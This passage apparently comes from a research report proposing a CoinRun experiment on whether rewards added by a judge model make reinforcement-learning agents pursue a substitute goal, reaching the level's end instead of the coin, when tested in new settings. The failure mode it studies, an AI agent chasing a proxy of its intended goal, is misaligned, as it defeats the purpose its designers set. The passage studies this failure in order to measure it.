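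The robot and game experiments with added rewards mostly tested agents on the tasks they had practised. Studies that test agents in new settings do not always isolate the effect of an added reward. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, cites results in which robot policies trained by reinforcement learning succeeded about 75% of the time in scenes unlike those in training, compared with 55% for policies that had only imitated demonstrations. In familiar scenes, the figures were 94% and 78%. The advantage of reinforcement learning carried over to the new scenes, but the comparison does not separate the effect of an added reward from that of practice itself.

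CoinRun would be a good starting point for a direct test, because the goal and its substitute are easy to tell apart. Such an experiment could work as follows:

1. The researchers train agents on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, using five different rewards: the environment reward alone, the same with a novelty bonus, with a judge's score added directly, with that score in potential-based form, and with the potential-based form of a score that ignores what is on the screen. The last of these is a control for the possibility that any extra signal helps by keeping the agent moving.
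2. They repeat the training with the coin placed at random in 2% and in 10% of the levels.
3. They save each agent at regular intervals and compare agents that have the same success rate in training, as well as agents that have trained for the same number of steps.
4. They switch off the judge, stop all learning, and test the agents on levels with new backgrounds, new obstacles and coins in new places.
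5. They count two kinds of failure separately, as Langosco and colleagues did. Either the agent dies or gets stuck, or it reaches the end of the level without the coin.

The third step matters because shaped agents usually learn faster. After equal training, they might do better on new levels only because they have learned more of the training task. If they still did better than unshaped agents with the same success rate in training, the judge's rewards would have helped them learn something of lasting use. If they missed the coin more often at that rate, the added reward would have sped up learning by strengthening the substitute goal.

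Training runs would take most of the compute. Detecting a difference of five percentage points near a success rate of 50% takes about 1,600 test episodes per group, which is easy to run in a simulator. But episodes played by the same agent all depend on whatever goal that agent happened to learn, so 1,600 episodes from a single run would give a very precise estimate of that agent's performance but very little information about the training method. Many experiments with judge models had between three and ten runs per method, and some had only one.
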